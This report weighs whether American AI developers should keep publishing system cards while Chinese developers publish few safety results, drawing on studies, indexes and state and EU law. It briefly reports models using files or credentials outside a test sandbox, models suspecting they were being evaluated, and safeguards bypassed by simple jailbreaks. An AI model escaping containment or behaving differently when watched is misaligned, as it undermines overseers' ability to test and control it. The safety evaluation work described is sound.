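# Safety disclosure by American AI developers when Chinese developers publish little

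## What system cards contain and why publishing them is disputed

A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is the public report that a developer issues when it releases an AI model. It describes what the model can do, how it performed in safety tests, which safeguards are in place and what risk remains. The leading American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, issue one with each major model, and their cards contain precise findings, such as the share of known software flaws that a model rediscovered. Chinese developers have mostly released models without such findings. Many of those models have open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's files and, with the right hardware, run, test and change them. Whether American companies should keep publishing such findings when Chinese developers mostly do not is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal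 on what the cards contain and how much of it the law requires.

### Inside a current card

A card usually opens with a short account of the model's training and general abilities, which differs little from a product announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports gains in coding, computer use and scientific reasoning, and compares the model with its predecessors.

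Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do or help with something seriously harmful, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or acting outside human control. Anthropic's November 2026 release shows how specific the findings can be. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

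To measure cyber ability, Anthropic counted how many of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published the model could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To study control, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version.

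The biology tests rely more on human judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants worked with the model on demanding research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

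A system card next describes the model's safeguards, which are usually classifiers, separate programs that detect and block risky requests. It reports how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions. Cards also include unfavorable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers a similar range of topics, with sections on jailbreaks, false statements, mental health conversations, deception of users and whether the models obey restrictions.

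Finally, the developer uses its safety framework to judge how dangerous the model is. The framework is a published policy stating which abilities the developer intends to test for and what it intends to do at each level. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

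This judgement is the part of a card most open to dispute. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have reached it. He rejects the company's verdict on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. (The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers close in ability.) METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, so readers do not have to rely solely on the developer's claims. But Help Net Security reports that the new models more often voiced suspicion that they were under evaluation than other recent Claude models did, which makes their behaviour in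 real use harder to predict, even with outside testing.

### Four kinds of disclosure

People who argue about "safety disclosure" often mean different documents. A developer can publish its framework, test methods, test results or mitigation techniques, and a rival gains something different from each.

| What the developer publishes | What it contains | What a rival mainly learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Abilities to test for, thresholds, planned responses | Safety practice |
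| Test methods | Tasks, conditions, tools, scoring | Safety practice, and how to measure an ability |
| Test results | Findings tied to a named model | Capability |
| Mitigation techniques | How classifiers, monitoring and sandboxes work | Safety practice |

Frameworks reveal the least about capability, and they bind the companies that publish them rather loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Phrases like "may consider" left most companies free to decide later about steps as serious as pausing development. A rival could copy such a framework without learning how strong anyone's model is or changing much about its own conduct.

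Test methods are a mixed case. Another laboratory could imitate the idea behind Anthropic's vulnerability test from a one-sentence description. Doing so would teach it how to measure its own model, which helps only indirectly with improving it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. It proposes keeping many of these details confidential but showing them to independent auditors.

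A system card reveals a model's capability through its results. The 89.6% figure shows readers in Beijing as well as Washington what Anthropic's best model can do in one military and commercial field. The 3.1% sandbox figure, however, describes how the model tends to behave and reveals little about its ability. A rival that wants to know how far behind it is will care about capability results, while a regulator may care more about behavior.

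Descriptions of mitigation techniques mostly reveal safety practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer companion to its system cards, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, covering automated review, sandboxing and the blocking of dangerous actions. A competitor that adopted these methods would run a safer laboratory. The worry about publishing them is more that attackers might look for gaps than that rivals would make progress.

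### What the law requires

For years American companies published all this by choice, and no federal statute requires them to now. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Two states have passed laws on frontier models, but only California's is in force so far.

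That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Each must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but most need only give basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and include in its transparency reports summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. The penalty for a violation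 is up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

The largest American developers must therefore publish, but they have wide discretion over how much. The statute requires summaries but sets no minimum level of detail, and an analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". A company could probably comply with a few pages. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keeps the original for five years. The summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the state are confidential. Companies could therefore legally remove much of the system-card detail that worries critics of publication.

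SB 53 could cover Chinese developers, because its definitions do not depend on where a company is based. The duty to report begins when a developer makes a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", wording that fits an open-weights release well. The revenue test counts affiliates, so a laboratory inside a large technology group would easily meet it, but an independent start-up might not and would then not have to report any test results. The law does not cover a model trained below the computing threshold. Even where the law applies, California would have to enforce a civil penalty against a company that may have no staff or assets in the state.

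New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It too requires a transparency report, accepts a system card in its place and permits redactions for trade secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also publish a framework. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which on its face includes a Chinese model in use there. Unlike SB 53, the act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The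 state will publish a list of those that have, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, so from 2027 anyone will be able to check whether a Chinese company is on it.

A federal law could still override both state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump's administration has attacked state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

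In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator sees far more than the public does. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" to notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, of their safety framework and to give it a report on each model before the model reaches the market. Signatories need to publish only summarised versions of these documents, and only "as necessary". The summaries can omit sensitive detail without formal redaction.

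The AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that places a model on the European market, so it applies to Chinese developers more clearly than either state law does. It exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese developer could still meet every European obligation while publishing little more than a summary.

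### The dispute

Critics of the American practice say that publication informs rivals. A Chinese laboratory can learn from a precise result what the best American model can do and how far behind its own model is, while American developers get no comparable result in return. Defenders reply that publication reveals little, because a competent rival can test most released models for itself and learns nothing from a card about how to build one. They also argue that when the leading companies report their tests, customers, researchers and governments begin to expect the same of other developers, including those in China. These views conflict less than their advocates tend to suppose. A rival may learn a good deal from a card about Mythos, whose full cyber abilities only approved organisations can try, and almost nothing from a card about a model that anyone can query for a few dollars. The same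 card may also serve as a template for a Chinese developer that has never written one. How much weight each view deserves depends on the kind of disclosure and on what Chinese developers already publish and know.

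## What Chinese developers publish about safety tests

Critics who say that American companies get nothing in return for publishing system cards assume that Chinese developers publish hardly any safety results. The broadest check of that assumption is an October 2026 report by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published result, meaning a specific finding from a safety test tied to a named model. That percentage is low enough to support the critics, but it depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted and leaves out any tests that companies ran but did not publish.

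### How SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis reviewed model releases by nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) up to 15 September 2026. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. According to the Reuters account in The Indian Express, only nine releases (1.1%) had a safety test result available at or before launch. The other 22 results appeared after launch. Researchers can still learn from a late result, but it does not help a customer who has already adopted the model, and a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

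The researchers counted results on harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as disclosures. A release could therefore be in the group of 31 with a toxicity score and nothing on cyberattacks or biology. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion. They did not count a general statement that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it.

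The 31 releases with results and the 813 without any disclosure make up 844 of the 857 releases. Neither news account explains the other 13. They probably had some safety material that fell short of the definition, such as a finding that the researchers could not match to one version, but this is a guess. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share of releases with disclosures only to about 5%.

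The treatment of variants matters far more. Developers often release a model in several sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not apply the main model's result to the others. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest would score 12.5%, while a company that publishes an identical report and releases only the large model would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

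The strict rule has some justification. A variant that a company has trained further can refuse fewer harmful requests than its parent, so a result for one may not hold for the other. But a much smaller version of a model is unlikely to be better at hacking than the full-sized one, and few people would expect a separate report on it. If only one in five of the 857 releases were a distinct model, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different one, the share with results would be about 18%. Nobody has published the actual proportion of distinct models. The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many important Chinese models have safety results.

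Chinese regulators, by contrast, can count several models as one. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 filings in the national registry of generative AI, where DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry. Counting by model family would give a total far below 857 and hide cases where a company tested one version but not the next.

The percentage is also lower because the total includes 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products. Even if every result belonged to a product, excluding the research models would raise the share only to about 4%. Including models from as far back as 2021 also lowers the percentage, because developers everywhere rarely published system cards like those Anthropic and OpenAI issue today. A count limited to 2026 would better reflect current practice.

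The study gives no comparable figure for American developers. They also release small models, previews and minor updates, and Reuters says only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for "some" major launches. Under the same rules, their share would surely be below 100% and probably still well above 3.6%, but the study doesn't show the size of the gap.

Another finding in the report avoids most of these problems. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model, one near the limit of current ability, with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The finding holds whether or not small variants are counted, and it concerns the results that matter most in the dispute. The standard is strict, since a model with published cyber results but none on biology would not meet it.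 The finding also dates from mid-September 2026, before Moonshot and DeepSeek published safety material in the last three months of the year.

### Flagship models compared

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, recorded what seven companies, including American ones, had published about dangerous-capability evaluations of their flagship models. It covered four areas of risk and judged how detailed each account was. Comparing one model from each company avoids the problem of variants.

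| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber offence | Automating AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Length of model report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | High detail | High detail | High detail | High detail | 122 pages |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High detail | High detail | High detail | 17 pages |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High detail, outside tests only | 31.5 pages |
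| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal, no numbers | Minimal, no numbers | None | None | 14.5 pages |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None | No card found |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None | 22 pages |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None | 12.5 pages |

DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 contains nothing on safety evaluations. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, devoted one page out of 12.5 to safety. Anthropic wrote 36 pages on frontier risks alone, and its biology section covered more than ten evaluations, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire a biological weapon.

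xAI's row in the table is as empty as those of the two Chinese companies, and Meta reported testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no numbers. The table shows that three American companies published a great deal, while four companies, two of them American, published little or nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair to Zhipu, because its report on GLM-4 dates from 2024, when expectations were lower.

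The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded each company in six domains. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all received an F, as did Mistral of France.

An F here differs slightly in meaning from the "None" of a year earlier because dangerous-capability evaluations are only one of six indicators behind the grade. The others are how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, trials of whether people do better with the model's help, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. A company could publish some test results and still get an F because nobody outside the company had checked them. The panel relied on public documents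 and a voluntary survey, which Z.ai answered and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so it would have missed most private testing.

In the 2026 edition, the panel found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted some safety research built into its products. It credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models tend to misbehave. Both received a D for information sharing, the same grade as xAI, while DeepSeek received a D-. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, noted that the company had not reported agent-security results of its own.

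The index covers only three of SemiAnalysis's nine companies, leaving out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. Still, two reviews with different methods both found that, up to mid-2026, leading Chinese developers had published far less about dangerous capabilities than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Judging by xAI and Mistral, other companies outside China had not published much more than the Chinese developers.

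### Tests that companies keep private

Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, not internal testing. Companies that publish no results may therefore still have tested their models.

There is little doubt that Chinese companies test the content their models produce. Qian notes that since 2023 developers have had to file every public-facing model with regulators before launch. That process includes a security assessment, and according to Compliance Week, a trade publication, regulators also collect details of training data, algorithms and safety controls during inspections. The assessment deals with what a model says, not with whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. There is much less evidence about that kind of testing.

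DeepSeek has received the most attention. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek states, in a general document about its models, that it conducts safety evaluations and adversarial testing and is developing internal systems to manage risk. The document gives no findings for any particular model, so SemiAnalysis would not have counted it. In a more specific account from September 2025, an anonymous source claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release and does not mention the tests publicly.

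One sceptic, writing in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five, and adds that secrecy would be a problem even if it did. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends heavily on the words "state-of-the-art". DeepSeek could be running simpler tests than Anthropic's, in which case both the source and the sceptic would be right. A single unnamed source is not enough to establish that the tests exist, but the lack of published results is no evidence against them, because the source says DeepSeek keeps its tests private.

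DeepSeek's paper on R1 in the journal *Nature* shows that the company can report safety results when it chooses to. The paper appeared in September 2025, eight months after the model, and included safety results that the original technical report lacked. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article by the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, notes that, according to DeepSeek's technical papers, jailbreak attempts succeeded up to three times as often on the company's model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

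DeepSeek ran its own comparison with American competitors and published an unflattering result. It responded with a "risk control system", an additional layer of protection around the model. China Media Project doubts that the system works well, because the project's staff quickly obtained instructions for making drugs and weapons on DeepSeek's own website. Protections on that website also would not apply when people download R1's open weights and run the model themselves.

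The jailbreak figure measures how easily users can get past a model's restrictions, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure how much the model's answers would help a competent attacker. A Chinese developer can therefore publish serious safety results and still leave an American reader with little idea of its model's most dangerous abilities.

Outside groups do some of the safety testing in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. SuperCLUE, a private benchmarking group, had published a safety benchmark in September 2023.

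In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model was rated "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, which leaves two above medium. These ratings suggest that CAICT was not trying to flatter Chinese developers.

CAICT has since announced a new round for 2026 and is trying to recruit developers through an industry alliance. Most of the results it has reported are anonymous, so readers can learn that some Chinese models carry high risks but not which ones. The anonymous results cannot help a customer choose a model or an American laboratory judge a competitor. CAICT, a state-linked institute, evidently knows more about Chinese models than it tells the public, much as the EU's AI Office receives fuller reports than European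 companies have to publish.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, as of June 2025, the association did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. China does have expertise in AI safety, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a detailed safety framework with Concordia, a safety organisation. The sceptic on LessWrong discounts this example because the laboratory is not a frontier developer.

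It matters to the dispute whether Chinese developers are withholding safety test results or have not run the tests. A company that tests its models for cyber ability and keeps the results private can compare them with Anthropic's published numbers, while Anthropic has to estimate that company's results. Critics object to this one-way exchange. A company that has never run the tests has no results to withhold and may not know how dangerous its own model is. Demanding that it publish would achieve little until it learned to test. The evidence suggests that most of the large companies test content privately, but it leaves open whether they test for dangerous capabilities, even in DeepSeek's case.

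### Reasons for the silence

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese rules do not require this information. SemiAnalysis concluded that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess the risks posed by a model's capabilities or publish the results. Qian's study of the registry supports this. Regulators designed the registry to monitor AI's influence on public discourse and social stability. It tracks families of models, so most updates never appear in it. A developer could make a model much better at finding software flaws without any change to the model's entry.

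A new version of the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities. Yet it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. Compliance Week argues that regulators could extend the existing security assessment to cover capability without a new legal theory. They would need standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file. This change would produce more testing, though the results might well go only to the regulator.

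The law cannot be the whole explanation, because American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for years before California required anything of them. Chinese and American companies seem to see safety work differently. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to China around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly criticized leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". A company with this attitude will prepare only the content assessment that the regulator requires.

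Some observers point to small safety teams and scarce resources. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories remain short of advanced chips and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones. Several people its visitors met argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. That may be true, but Chinese companies want Washington to lift export controls, so they have an interest in making the argument. Pressure to release quickly may matter as much. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has published *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of China's national safety standard for generative AI services. It includes a note expressing doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures amid "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration".

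These accounts rest on interviews and expert judgement, without figures for how many people work on safety at each company. A shortage of staff would explain missing tests better than missing publications, because a company that already has a result can easily add it to a technical report. The example of xAI gives the staffing explanation some support. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and xAI's disclosures were closer to those of the Chinese companies than to Anthropic's.

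Chinese developers may publish little because they fear alarming regulators or customers, but the evidence for this is indirect. CAICT anonymises most of its results, which suggests that somebody expects harm from naming a model, and its industry partners would have reason to prefer anonymity. After DeepSeek published a jailbreak figure, China Media Project used it to question China's claim to lead on AI safety, a criticism that DeepSeek's competitors could avoid by publishing nothing. American developers run the same risk when they publish unfavourable findings, yet several do so regularly. Showing that fear keeps Chinese companies quiet would require testimony from inside a company or a case where a regulator punished one for a candid report.

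The suggestion that investors do not reward disclosure has the least evidence. Chinese developers have attracted users and capital without detailed safety reports, but this is equally consistent with every other explanation. Testing the suggestion would require comparing how investors or large customers treated similar companies that did and did not publish. So few Chinese developers have published results at launch that there has been almost nothing to compare.

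## The argument that system cards help Chinese rivals

Leading Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities, so system cards carry information mostly from America to China. In the strongest form of their argument, critics say this information helps developers that are behind. Such a developer has fewer chips than the leader and less room for failed experiments, so it gains from anything that shows which experiments are worth running. System cards contain a good deal of that information, and they are free to read on the day the model is released. Critics argue that when the lead is a matter of months, saving a rival a few weeks is a real loss, and the American developer gets nothing similar in return.

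### What a rival can learn from a card

Knowing that something is possible helps a laboratory decide whether to attempt it. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers and turn many of them into working attacks, with minimal human steering. Before then, a laboratory short of chips would have been taking a gamble by devoting a large share of them to this goal. Afterwards it knew that current methods could achieve it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, cites Anthropic's launch post, which said that the company had not deliberately trained some of these skills and that they emerged as the model improved in general. A rival could infer that it would gain such skills by building a better model, without a secret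 method for teaching it to hack.

A card also helps a rival work out when a developer first had an ability. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A Chinese laboratory that compared itself only with American models already announced would have underestimated the gap by six weeks. The card also gives scores on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anyone can run CyberGym on their own model and compare the scores.

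In the same month, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) compared the card's figures with the best published results from competitors. Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by a median of 13.1 points on those 17. The card's figures were Anthropic's own, and nobody had independently verified them. But a Chinese laboratory could certainly work out the lead from the public card, just as a trade magazine did.

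Anthropic went further and published its own rate of progress. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, improvement had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast. An outsider could not have calculated this, because most of the benchmarks are internal. A rival could conclude that if it planned only to match today's best American model in a year, it would still be well behind. However, the range is wide, and Anthropic warned that the estimate rested on few models and that the faster pace might not continue.

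The choice of what to test can be as informative as the scores. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of Anthropic's staged hacking puzzles on every attempt, and the company wrote that it was switching to flaws in real software because the puzzles no longer revealed much. A laboratory still tuning its models for such puzzles could learn from this to make the same switch. Anthropic also devoted about a dozen pages to whether the model speeds up AI research. Technical staff estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive, but the company calculated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed, since experiments also need computing power. In a separate survey, staff listed what the model still did badly, such as managing vague tasks that last a week and checking its own work. This gives a competitor building research agents a list of unsolved problems from people who have used a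 stronger model than its own.

Publishing test methods can also help rivals, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks that a computer can score, and a well-designed test can double as training material. Anthropic described one such test in detail. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, along with part of the browser stripped of some of its defences, and asked for an attack that would copy a secret file. The model earned half a point for partial control and a full point for running its own code. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them to see whether the model could exploit others. A competent rival could build a similar exercise around other software.

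The card also covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. In its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic used versions without safeguards when refusals might hide an ability, supplied tools, studied failures and rewrote its prompts to address them. Outside testers found that performance on cyber tasks was still rising when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. A rival might conclude that its own models can do more than its tests suggest, and that letting them work longer would be an easy way to find out.

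Safeguards are even easier to imitate, at least on paper. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted risky cyber requests into three classes: those with almost no innocent use, such as making computer worms; those with some innocent uses, such as developing exploits; and those that are mostly innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It monitored for all three and let only vetted partners use the model. Four months later, Z.ai took similar steps with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls and gave selected security partners access first.

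The claim that system cards help Chinese developers with safeguards is the weakest part of the critics' case. There is no evidence that Z.ai took the idea for its safeguards from Anthropic's card, and better safeguards on a Chinese model would hardly harm Americans. A description also doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce the protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

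The argument is stronger when applied to what cards reveal about a company's own security. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that Google stated in its card for Gemini 2.5 that it had aligned its protections with the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The lowest level is enough to deter hobbyists, while the highest should stop the most capable attackers in the world. A foreign intelligence service planning to steal the model's weights would find it useful to know that Google claimed only level two.

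### What comes back

A Chinese planner who wanted to know how far Anthropic had got could read a system card of about 245 pages, but American developers had no comparable document on Chinese progress. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported widely differing American estimates. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that Chinese laboratories were keeping very good systems private.

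By August, however, Z.ai was publishing its own cyber results. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model's scores beside those of American competitors. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* identifies the figures for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
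| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai announced them, but they are specific, and most are unflattering to Z.ai. Anthropic can use them to see that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Once Z.ai had released the weights, American testers could also measure the model themselves. The claim that American developers get nothing back is therefore exaggerated, at least where the Chinese model has open weights.

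The complaint has more force for models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. Z.ai's scores don't show when it first had GLM-5.3 working or whether it already uses a stronger model internally, whereas Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview. This may come to matter more, because Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary.

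### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Rivals can test most American models for themselves, but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. None of the partners was Chinese. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, citing the New York Times, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and that the company refused on the spot. The public learned about the model's abilities largely from Anthropic's own publications and from tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

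Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs quoted by ChinaTalk, argued that when the best models are no longer sold to the public, laboratories that are behind can no longer distil them (train their own models on the outputs). They will also find it harder to learn how such models work or solve problems. A detailed system card then becomes one of the few ways left to study the leading models.

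The Mythos Preview card reports findings of this kind about both the model's strengths and its limits. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other frontier model had done. They estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox. A Chinese official defending power stations could learn from these findings which stations to worry about first. A Chinese developer could learn which problems the leader had yet to solve, and so where it might catch up or get ahead.

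But Anthropic left out what a rival would want most. It attributed the jump in ability to particular advances by its human researchers but declined to describe them, calling the details "research-sensitive", though it told outside reviewers more. It described the training data as public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which is true of almost any large model. The 245 pages cover how strong Mythos Preview was and where it failed, but include almost nothing about how to build such a model.

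A shorter card would also not have kept Beijing from learning that a model like Anthropic's was possible. Anthropic wanted companies to fix their software before attackers had similar models, and it could hardly persuade them to hurry without saying what the model could do. A writer for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, also quoted by ChinaTalk, understood the company to be reasoning that publicity about the threat would drive the defence. Anthropic could have withheld only the details, such as the date of first internal use, the index of its progress, the design of the Firefox test and the list of weaknesses. A critic has to show that these details in particular helped Chinese rivals.

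### How China reacted

ChinaTalk found few Chinese commentators who loudly doubted the claims in Anthropic's announcement, and described the general mood as slightly grudging respect. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, said that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". This is close to the critics' complaint, but the account was making a point about marketing. It saw the announcement as a way to justify high prices and keep control over customers before a possible share offering.

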